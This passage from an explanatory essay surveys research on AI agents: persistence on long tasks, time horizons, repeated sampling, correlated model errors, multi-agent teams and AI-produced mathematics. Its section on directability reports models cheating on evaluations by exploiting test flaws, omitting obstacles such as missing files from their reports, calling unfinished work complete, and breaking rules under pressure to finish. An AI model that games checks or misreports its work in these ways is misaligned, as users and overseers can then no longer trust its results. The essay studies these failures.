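In an easier version of the dish, the controllers evolved a constant backward push that kept the body near the food without using its senses. Shkolnikov had not intended this, and a hand-built controller that did use the senses performed better. A more capable AI with its own drive might also settle on behaviour its users never wanted, and Shkolnikov warns that its persistence could carry that behaviour from one task to the next.

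## Tests of whether AI agents persist and follow the goal they are given

An AI agent can abandon a task, report that unfinished work is complete, or keep working on something nobody asked for, even though it doesn't get tired or bored. Persistence means continuing until the task is done. Directability is the degree to which an AI system works on the goal its user gives it, within the limits the user sets. Researchers have tested both, mostly on computer tasks whose results a program can check.

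### Why a tireless agent stops early

A language model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, and this text is called its context. An agent's context includes its instructions, its earlier actions and the output of its tools, so it fills up during a long task. The software around the model, often called a harness, can summarise this record, but the summary may leave out an early decision that matters later.

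Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *The Horizon Gap* that people often confuse the length of a task with the size of a model's context and with memory. A model with a huge context may retain nothing from one session to the next, and a model with a small context can complete a long task if it has a good harness.

A larger context window would not solve the whole problem. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a 2025 study of agents that browse the web. Their success rates could fall from 40% to 50% on short versions of a task to below 10% when the same task came with a long history of earlier interaction, even though the information they needed was still in their context. Agents mostly failed because they lost track of their original objective and got stuck repeating themselves. In long programming sessions, agents reread files they had already processed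 and repeated commands that had already failed.

Unless a person or a program checks the work, an agent's run also usually ends when the model reports that the task is done. Chen and colleagues list reporting half-finished work as complete among the typical failures. Training can make this more likely if it relies mainly on short examples, which show little of what to do after several attempts have failed.

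### Collecting 100 items

In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate persistence from skill with a benchmark called PushBench. In its main test, an agent searches a software project for items that fit a description and submits them. A program counts the valid ones, ignoring duplicates, and the agent succeeds only if it reaches a set number. Each item is fairly easy to find, so if an agent falls short, lack of skill is probably not the reason.

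The researchers tested two commercial agents on the longest lists, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Sonnet 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4). Both companies have since released stronger models. Each agent solved seven of nine tasks that asked for 50 items, but only three of nine that asked for 100. Telling the agents to keep a checklist of what they had found and how much remained did not change either result.

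A longer list should be harder even for an agent that works equally well throughout. If it has a seven in nine chance of completing 50 items, it has about a 60% chance of completing two batches of 50, so we would expect five or six successes in nine tasks. The agents had only three, but with so few tasks the difference could be chance. Both agents attempted the same nine tasks, with and without the checklist, so the four matching results are not independent. The scoring is also strict. The agents found many valid items on average even when the list called for 100, and a user might be happy with most of a list.

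Another experiment helps explain why agents fall short. Cai and colleagues built simple agents from three OpenAI models and varied the harness. The ordinary harness let the model stop at any point. Another prevented it from stopping before it reached the target. The most elaborate also recorded submitted items and searched pages, removed duplicates, and directed the model to pages it had not seen. The table shows the share of 36 tasks, with targets from 10 to 100 items, that each combination of model and harness completed.

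| Model | Ordinary harness | Harness that refuses early stopping | Harness that also tracks progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3% | 8% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | 33% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 47% | 69% |

Keeping track of the models' progress helped much more than forcing them to continue. With the ordinary harness, GPT-4.1 mini kept making submissions, but 88% of them were duplicates. It lacked the ability to keep a list, a complement to intelligence that nearly everyone has.

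However, the harness did some of the work by also submitting items that had merely turned up in the model's searches. In one version of the experiment, GPT-4.1 completed 72% of the tasks with this feature and 44% without it.

PushBench results depend on both the model and its harness. On a set of small code repairs, the researchers' own agents never succeeded with the ordinary harness, whereas Aider, a ready-made coding assistant, completed 92% of the tasks. A company that wants a persistent agent may gain more by improving the harness than by waiting for a more intelligent model.

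### Too little persistence and too much

Developers can also change how long an agent persists by changing its training data. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained a small language model to imitate about 59,000 recorded runs by a stronger one. They cut off the recordings at four lengths, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and trained a separate copy of the model on each version. Each copy then made eight attempts at every task in a benchmark of computer tasks. The last three columns of the table show successes out of eight on individual tasks.

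| Recordings cut off at | Successful attempts, all tasks | Tasks solved at least once | Updating a Fortran program | Web scraper | Task in the Vim text editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 78 | 24 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 8,192 tokens | 97 | 25 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 12,288 tokens | 111 | 29 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 16,384 tokens | 110 | 26 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The model trained on the shortest recordings gave up too easily. When its web scraper, a program that collects data from websites, produced bad data, it sometimes accepted the data or corrected only the final report. The model trained on the longest recordings sometimes kept working when it should have stopped. It wrote a working program, then broke it while trying to fix a minor formatting issue. On the Vim task, this model succeeded in three of eight attempts, compared with five for the model trained on 8,192 tokens, and took 23 steps on average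 instead of 13.

Dang and colleagues treat a difference of one or two successes in eight as noise, so the fall from five to three proves little. The web scraper's fall from eight to five is larger, but success was lower still at the intermediate length, which doesn't fit a steady drift towards too much persistence. The overall figures are better evidence of excess persistence, because successful runs grew from 10.8 to 12.7 steps on average between the two longest settings, while the number of successes stayed the same. The improvement on the Fortran task suggests that agents do learn something useful from long examples, because completing that task requires seeing the program fail and then repairing it.

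Perseverance helps an agent, and presumably a person, only when combined with judgement about whether more work will improve the result, although Cox and Terman's raters treated it as a trait people could hardly have too much of. Training can supply some of this judgement. When Dang and colleagues trained the model first on the 8,192-token recordings and then on the most predictable three-quarters of the long ones, successes rose from 110 to 126. Using all the long recordings in the second stage gave 123, so most of the gain came from training in two stages rather than from selecting the most predictable recordings.

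### Longer tasks since 2024

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published RE-Bench, an early comparison of how people and agents use extra time. It gave both the same machine-learning research problems. The agents did better than human experts when each had two hours, but the experts gained more from additional time and did better when each had eight hours or more. Agents then could keep working all day, but they gained little from most of the extra hours.

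Tasks from RE-Bench later became part of a larger collection that METR uses to measure time horizons. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it would complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Pay skilled people to do each task, and average the times of those who succeed.
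2. Have the agent attempt each task about six times.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. Find the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human experts came to each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. Someone who knew the project might need less time. METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent parts. PushBench's lists are not long tasks by that standard, since several agents could each do part of a list.

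*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks were too few or too short to measure anything beyond that. The estimates had also become more sensitive to how METR analysed the data. That March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

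*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's latest results, which add much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks AI models can finish, measured by how long they take a person, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Whatever kept the agents of 2024 from using more than a few hours well now limits work of this kind much less.

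Most of this progress is on tasks with answers that a program can check. Models did much worse on the update's tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent that can't tell whether its latest draft is better than the previous one has no good basis for deciding whether to continue, so persistence may not help much in such work.

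In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to use AI to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6. This was a pilot on a single task, and it tested people working with AI, so it does not show whether agents working alone still gain less from extra time than experts do.

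### Whether agents recover from errors

A 50% chance of success is too low for much useful work, so it also matters how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose a task is a series of steps, and any of them can end the attempt. If the risk of failure (the hazard) is the same for every minute of human working time, an agent's chance of completing a task of length t is

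S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

where h is its 50% horizon. An agent with a horizon of one hour has a 50% chance at one hour, a 25% chance at two hours and about a 6% chance at four. It would be 80% reliable only on tasks about a third as long as its horizon, and 99% reliable only on tasks about one sixty-ninth as long. The arithmetic is much the same as in Kremer's O-ring model, where a small chance of failure at each task ruins most long chains of production. Freedom from fatigue keeps the hazard from rising late in the day but does not bring it to zero.

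Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he cites a new analysis of METR's data that used a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution. One can write it as

S(t) = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant when k is 1. It falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. The analysis put k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows the resulting chances of success for a horizon of one hour.

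| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 2.6% | 14% |

If people and agents had the same horizon, people would do better on very long tasks and worse on short ones. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) reports a similar difference in another measure. The 80% horizons of leading models since GPT-4 have been about 20% as long as their 50% horizons, compared with only about 4% for people. The ratio for models has hardly changed, although their 50% horizon grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

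Mineault and colleagues infer that models have become better at avoiding errors but not at recovering from them. People learn during a task, have sudden insights, and return to a problem with fresh ideas after a break. They also monitor their own performance and change their approach when it isn't working. Claude Code did not do this when the researchers asked it for an app to practise chess endgames. It kept inventing illegal positions, although it had already loaded software that could have checked them. The researchers expected later models to fix this particular fault.

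This is a plausible account of what people do well, but METR's curves can't establish it. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as a falling hazard. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a horizon of four hours on half of them and 15 minutes on the rest. It would complete 45% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that gave 45% at one hour would give only 4% at four. The agent's success rate falls more slowly than that because nearly all the long tasks it completes come from the half it is better at, even though its hazard never falls during a task.

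METR's data contain such a mixture. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying after a failure could therefore help with only some of the tasks it failed. The human figures also combine many contractors with different skills, which could make the human hazard seem to fall even if no individual recovered from errors especially well.

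Zhao suggests using repeated runs to separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, an agent that completes a one-hour task twice has faced as much risk as one that completes a similar two-hour task once, so the two results should be equally likely. If agents complete the one-hour task twice more often than they complete the two-hour task once, the hazard probably rises during a task. In METR's older data, the five leading models that Zhao examined showed this pattern, which is the opposite of what Ord now believes. In the newer data, whether the pattern appears depends on how METR obtained the times humans need for the tasks. Zhao warns that the pattern could also arise because human time is a poor guide to a task's difficulty for an AI. To check this, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

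Nobody yet knows whether agents recover from errors worse than people do, and this uncertainty affects predictions of how reliable agents will be. For an agent with a horizon of 40 hours, the constant-hazard formula implies 99% reliability on tasks that take a person up to 35 minutes, whereas a k of 0.6 implies it only on tasks of up to about two minutes. Both figures extrapolate far beyond what METR can measure. If horizons keep doubling every few months, though, any given task will soon be short by comparison, and agents will complete it more reliably even if the shape of the curve never changes.

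### Keeping to the goal and the rules

A persistent agent is useful only if it pursues the right goal. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting flaws in a test or breaking the rules of a task. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted these attempts, so the model's poor directability made the measurement of its persistence unreliable. METR thinks the wording of its instructions may also have affected how often the model cheated, in which case the rate does not describe the model alone.

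An agent can also follow its instructions and then give a misleading account of the result. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that in two tests the models left out obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than an earlier model did. The same models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so directability can improve in one respect while getting worse in another. OpenAI also found that adding instructions to its coding agent made the omissions much less common.

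An omission of this kind can do more harm than an open failure. A user who doesn't learn that a file is missing may build a week of further work on a faulty result, when they could have supplied the file in a minute.

Making an agent more persistent can make it harder to direct. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger pressure to finish raised rule violations from 29.2% to 58.3% on tasks that no agent could complete within the rules. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that some of its Claude models had pursued their tasks recklessly during security tests. A good employee would usually stop and ask when a rule blocks a task. An agent that does the same will look less persistent on a test that counts only completed tasks, so developers who train for high scores on such tests may be training agents not to stop and ask.

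Most of these findings come from tests designed to expose problems, so they do not show how often agents cheat or break rules in ordinary use. But they weaken the claim that an AI needs no motivation of its own because someone can simply tell it what to do. Someone must also check that it solved the right problem by acceptable means, and more agents require more checking.

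## Tests of what copying an AI adds

A company running a thousand copies of an AI can give them all the same problem and keep the best answer, or divide a large job among them. Researchers have tested both uses, mostly on problems with known answers.

### Many attempts at one problem

If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, it fails with a chance of 1 − p. If k attempts are independent, they all fail with a chance of (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

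1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, then 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 459 give 99%. Unlike a model, a person could hardly make 459 independent attempts at one problem, because they would remember the earlier ones.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of reported faults in real software projects. The share of problems it solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Much of the later research builds on these results.

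If the model had had a 15.9% chance of solving each problem, the formula implies that 25 attempts would have solved nearly 99% of them. The actual rise was slower because the model's chance of success varied widely between problems. Suppose a model has a 20% chance on half of the problems in a set and no chance on the rest. It solves 10% of the set with one attempt per problem, but even 100 attempts per problem will solve only about half. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that such differences always keep the share solved below what the formula gives for the average p.

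When p is zero, extra attempts achieve nothing. Brown and colleagues gave Pythia models 10,000 attempts at each of a set of programming contest problems, and they solved none. The researchers suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. Ten thousand failures on a problem show that p is probably below about 0.03%, but don't prove that it is zero. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) points out that results from a given number of attempts cannot by themselves determine the success rate for a larger number.

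A hundred mathematicians have an advantage here because each has a different value of p for the same problem, and one of them may happen to know the trick it needs. A thousand copies of a model with the same instructions all have the same p. Training can also narrow the range of problems a model can solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that training on problems with checkable answers can raise a model's success rate on the first attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in 256 attempts.

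When a program can check the results, quantity can make up for quality, which Kremer assumed was impossible within a single chain of production. On SWE-bench Lite, a DeepSeek model given five attempts per problem solved 29.6% of the problems for about $11 in total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, solved 26.7% for $51 with one attempt per problem.

### Recognising the right answer

On SWE-bench Lite, the software projects' own tests showed which attempts had worked. Without such a check, an operator usually picks the most common answer or has another model score the answers. Brown and colleagues tried both methods on competition mathematics. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) used a trained model to help choose between answers to hard geometry problems. Bay and Yearick analysed a record of 256 attempts by a small model at each of 500 mathematics problems, and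 took the most common answer to each.

| Problems | Attempts at each | At least one right answer | Chosen answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (Brown and colleagues) | 100 | 82.9% | 40.5% |
| | 10,000 | 98.4% | 41.4% |
| Hard geometry (*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*) | 8 | 60.3% | 37.9% |
| | 16 | 68.9% | 38.0% |
| Mathematics (Bay and Yearick) | 256 | 88% | 45% |

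In the first two studies, extra attempts kept producing right answers to new problems, but the chosen answers hardly improved.

Voting fails on any problem where the most common answer is wrong. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts at a problem give the right answer, 40% give the same wrong answer, and the rest are scattered. Ten attempts will include at least one right answer 97% of the time. But in a vote among a thousand attempts, the wrong answer will almost certainly win, so voting does worse than a single attempt, which is right 30% of the time.

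Voting can also succeed when most attempts are wrong, as long as they are wrong in different ways. In Bay and Yearick's data, the model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the right answer was the most common one on 45%. The vote changed little after about 64 attempts.

When right answers are rare, finding them also requires a very good checker. If one answer in a thousand is right, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, about ten out of eleven accepted answers will be wrong. Software can check a formal proof almost perfectly, but nobody has a comparable check for whether a research question is worth pursuing.

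### How many opinions a thousand copies provide

An operator might also ask many copies for an estimate of something, such as how long a project will take, and average their answers. Averaging cancels errors in different directions, but not correlated errors, which are mistakes that the copies share.

A standard formula from survey research shows how much this matters. Suppose each of n opinions has an error with variance v, and any two errors have a correlation of r. The variance of the average error is:

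v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent opinions would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the n copies are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0.3, ten copies count as 2.7 independent opinions and a thousand count as about 3.3. No number of copies can count as more than 1/r independent opinions, which here is about 3.33.

This limit applies to averages, not to the search for a single success. Bay and Yearick found a correlation of about 0.40 between attempts across a set of problems, but almost none (0.0007) between repeated attempts at the same problem. On any one problem, every copy has the same chance of success and each attempt is nearly independent of the others, so a rare result will turn up eventually. But that chance varies from problem to problem, and when one copy tends towards a wrong answer, they all do.

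Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of asking several of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli calculates that independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

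Kohli estimates that panels of people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on questions like these. The comparison may favor people, because their own majority defined the right answers. If most people missed a subtlety that all the models noticed, the models' answers would count as a shared error. Li, Yu and Li (2026) used similar questions in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, and their panel of 32 models still counted as only about two votes by the same kind of measure.

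Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They counted only questions that both models got wrong, since two good models will often agree because both are right. In one collection of 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models had picked wrong answers at random. In another collection of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

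Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because people also fall for plausible wrong options. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. If this continues, using several models to check one another may become less useful as the models improve.

Shared judgement can also remove second chances. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About a fifth of the applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked people independently and at random, fewer than 1% would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unqualified, so careful human employers might have rejected them too. Still, a scientist whose unusual idea is rejected by one funder can try another, and this would help much less if every funder relied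 on a copy of the same model.

### Similar answers to open questions

Choosing a research topic or an approach to a problem has no single right answer, so variety is useful. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success.

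*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that any two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format, which raises their similarity score. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. Pairs in Jiang's data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

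The original study's best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. When Schaeffer and colleagues made nearly the same request to 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. But of the 12 topics they tried, time drew some of the least varied answers.

Neither team collected answers from people, so their results can't show whether 50 people would have varied more. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that did include people. On creative tasks, the models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did.

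### Dividing the work

Copies that divide a job start with the same knowledge. But whatever one copy learns during the job stays in its own context until it passes it on, and its message may leave out something important.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the simplest, agents worked separately and a program combined their results without checking them. The other three had a coordinator, discussion between the agents, or both. The researchers gave each team about the same total computing budget as the single agent and tested 260 combinations of model, team design and type of task. The table shows how much higher or lower the teams' success rates were, as a percentage of the single agent's rate.

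| Task | Difference with a team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Repairing software | −15% to −2% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% for separate agents, −19% with a coordinator |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis benefited because several agents could research different sources at once. With a coordinator, the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Planning suffered because each step depended on the one before. To make a wall from a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the recipe took no time to find and every agent could see the inventory. Teams of separate agents, with nobody to catch their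 mistakes, did worst on both planning and web research.

Teams also tended to help less when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This is a rough guide, because the researchers' statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. If this pattern holds, better AI models will make teamwork less valuable on today's tasks, although teams may still help with harder ones.

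Giving each team member a smaller computing budget is a fair test of teamwork, but an operator with spare computers might give every copy a full budget. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with specialised roles used two to three times as much computing as a single agent and tied with it at 73.9%. When both had the same number of model calls, the team scored 1.5 percentage points higher, which could easily be chance. *PACE* (2026) notes that a team may beat a single agent's one attempt just because the team made several, so the single agent should get several too.

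*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require combining several facts, when both were allowed equally long reasoning. The paper argues that teams lose information when their agents message one another. In line with Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that teams tend to do well on work that splits into separate parts and badly on work whose parts depend on one another.

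Communication can also grow much faster than the team. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and 80 agents form 3,160. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications processed the least text per agent when they had about eight members, and more per agent when they were larger. The amount of text processed doesn't measure the quality of the software, and a larger team might still be worth the extra processing if it finished sooner.

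### Why agents make poor teammates

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperation on 652 programming tasks. In each task, two agents had to add different features to the same software and could message each other at any time. The researchers chose compatible features that often required changes to the same code. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features.

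The agents ignored direct questions, sent information too late to be useful, and broke promises about what they would change. Exchanging messages reduced conflicts between their changes but did not raise the success rate. Two copies of one model have the same training, but neither copy could use that to work out what the other was doing. The tasks were designed to require coordination, so the result provides little evidence about jobs that divide into independent parts, and newer models may cooperate better.

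Teams of different models have more variety to draw on, but they don't always use it well. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had four models discuss each problem for four rounds and then vote. On five sets of difficult questions, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member, even when the researchers told them which member was the expert. In earlier studies, human teams usually matched their expert once they knew who it was.

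The models that Pappu and colleagues tested tended to compromise between the expert's view and the other members' views, and this got worse as teams grew. Compromising did limit the damage from a member instructed to sabotage the team. A human group can do better than its best member if people know different things and defer to whoever is right. Deferring was the harder of these two conditions for the models to meet.

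### Attempts to restore variety

Barak imagined speeding up science with a large simulated population of average people, who would presumably differ from one another as real people do. Copies of one model start out identical, so researchers have tried to make them differ.

Changing how a model picks its words does not seem to be enough to make its answers varied. Jiang and colleagues tried a method intended to produce more varied text, but 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased measured variety. On questions with a right answer, however, Kohli found that rewording the prompt or making the models' choices more random left the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step reduced this to 1.9, apparently because they also shared mistakes in reasoning.

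Giving agents different personas can improve their results. In one experiment in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), eight agents debated primary-school mathematics problems. They got 75.4% right when they all had the same persona and 85.7% when they had different ones. With only two agents, different personas made the results slightly worse.

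Yang and colleagues also report that two agents that differed, for example in their underlying model, could match or beat 16 identical ones. The models were small, and one test compared a mixture of three models with their average performance rather than with the best of the three. A mixture can easily beat the average and still be worse than its best member, as some of Kohli's panels were.

Choosing models for their differences seems to work better than choosing one from each company. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the panel was worth 1.9 votes, down from 2.2, because the best models tended to fail on the same questions. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members, swapping models in the top six for accuracy with models ranked 15th or lower. This raised their measure of variety by 25% to 56% and accuracy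 by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

These gains in accuracy are small, and finding the right replacements required questions with known answers. The gains also depend on separately trained models. A company that wants this variety has to pay for another training run or rent a competitor's model, so it loses some of the savings from copying.

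## What deployed AI systems have achieved and what held them back

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had AI models work on questions that nobody had publicly answered. Both companies could run many copies for as long as they were willing to pay for the computing power, so lack of effort can't explain much of what the models failed to achieve. In 2025, Anthropic had a model run a small shop, a job that depends more on money and other people. People contributed something different in each case.

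| | Mathematics | Biology | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the task | OpenAI, from problems mathematicians had posed | Anthropic's scientists | Anthropic and its partner, Andon Labs |
| Who supplied computing power | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who did the physical work | Nobody needed to | Anthropic's scientists | Andon Labs staff |
| Who checked the result | A proof-checking program for some problems, mathematicians for the rest | Anthropic's scientists, then outside biologists | The two companies, from the shop's accounts |

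### Four thousand open problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

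*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions, about 234 in all, were 6% of the problems it tried. Many were important. The model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems, and its results covered 90 problems on an AI-ranked list of the 500 leading open problems in mathematics.

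The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the most expensive version of OpenAI's chatbot, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues put this very roughly at $100 to $1,000, which would not pay for the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the whole run cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 per problem on which the model made progress.

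So the model succeeded without working on a problem for longer than people had. Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. Plentiful effort mattered because it let OpenAI try so many problems. A mathematician who gave each of 4,000 problems one working day would need about 16 years. One result needed more than the usual effort. OpenAI says its standard procedure did not produce the proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues infer from this that the proof used far more than three hours of computing.

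Selected successes, like biographies of famous people, can show that something isn't necessary for achievement. A few hundred results are enough to show that a model can settle hard, clearly stated problems without any drive of its own or colleagues in the field. They are much weaker evidence of how often a model would succeed on problems that somebody else picked.

Reported success rates vary widely for this reason. Leech and colleagues give a rate of 45% for an earlier OpenAI announcement, compared with 9% in October. In September the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get the ten solutions it published in August, a rate of 2%. Leaving out failures also lowers the reported cost. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding the ten solutions at roughly $2,000. If the rumour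 is right, and each failure cost as much as a success, the true cost was nearer $100,000.

It is also hard to tell how much the prompts helped. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the October proofs, along with summaries of how the model had tried to solve those problems. A prompt that suggests a promising method, rather than only stating the problem, supplies some of the judgement that mathematicians spend years acquiring.

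### Checking and understanding the proofs

Mathematics has an unusually good way of checking results. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372 problems. Someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians wanted proved, but this can be quick. The statement of the zeta function result, for example, is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

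Experts have to check proofs that have no Lean version. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error. The error was in one manuscript, but the other two relied on its construction. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more proofs that had needed repairs, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

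Errors spread this way because the new results depend on one another. For example, the model's 62-page proof about which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers had an independent 2% chance of containing a fatal error, the final result would have about a 6% chance of failing. Kremer's O-ring model uses the same arithmetic. A complete Lean proof of all three results would remove nearly all the risk.

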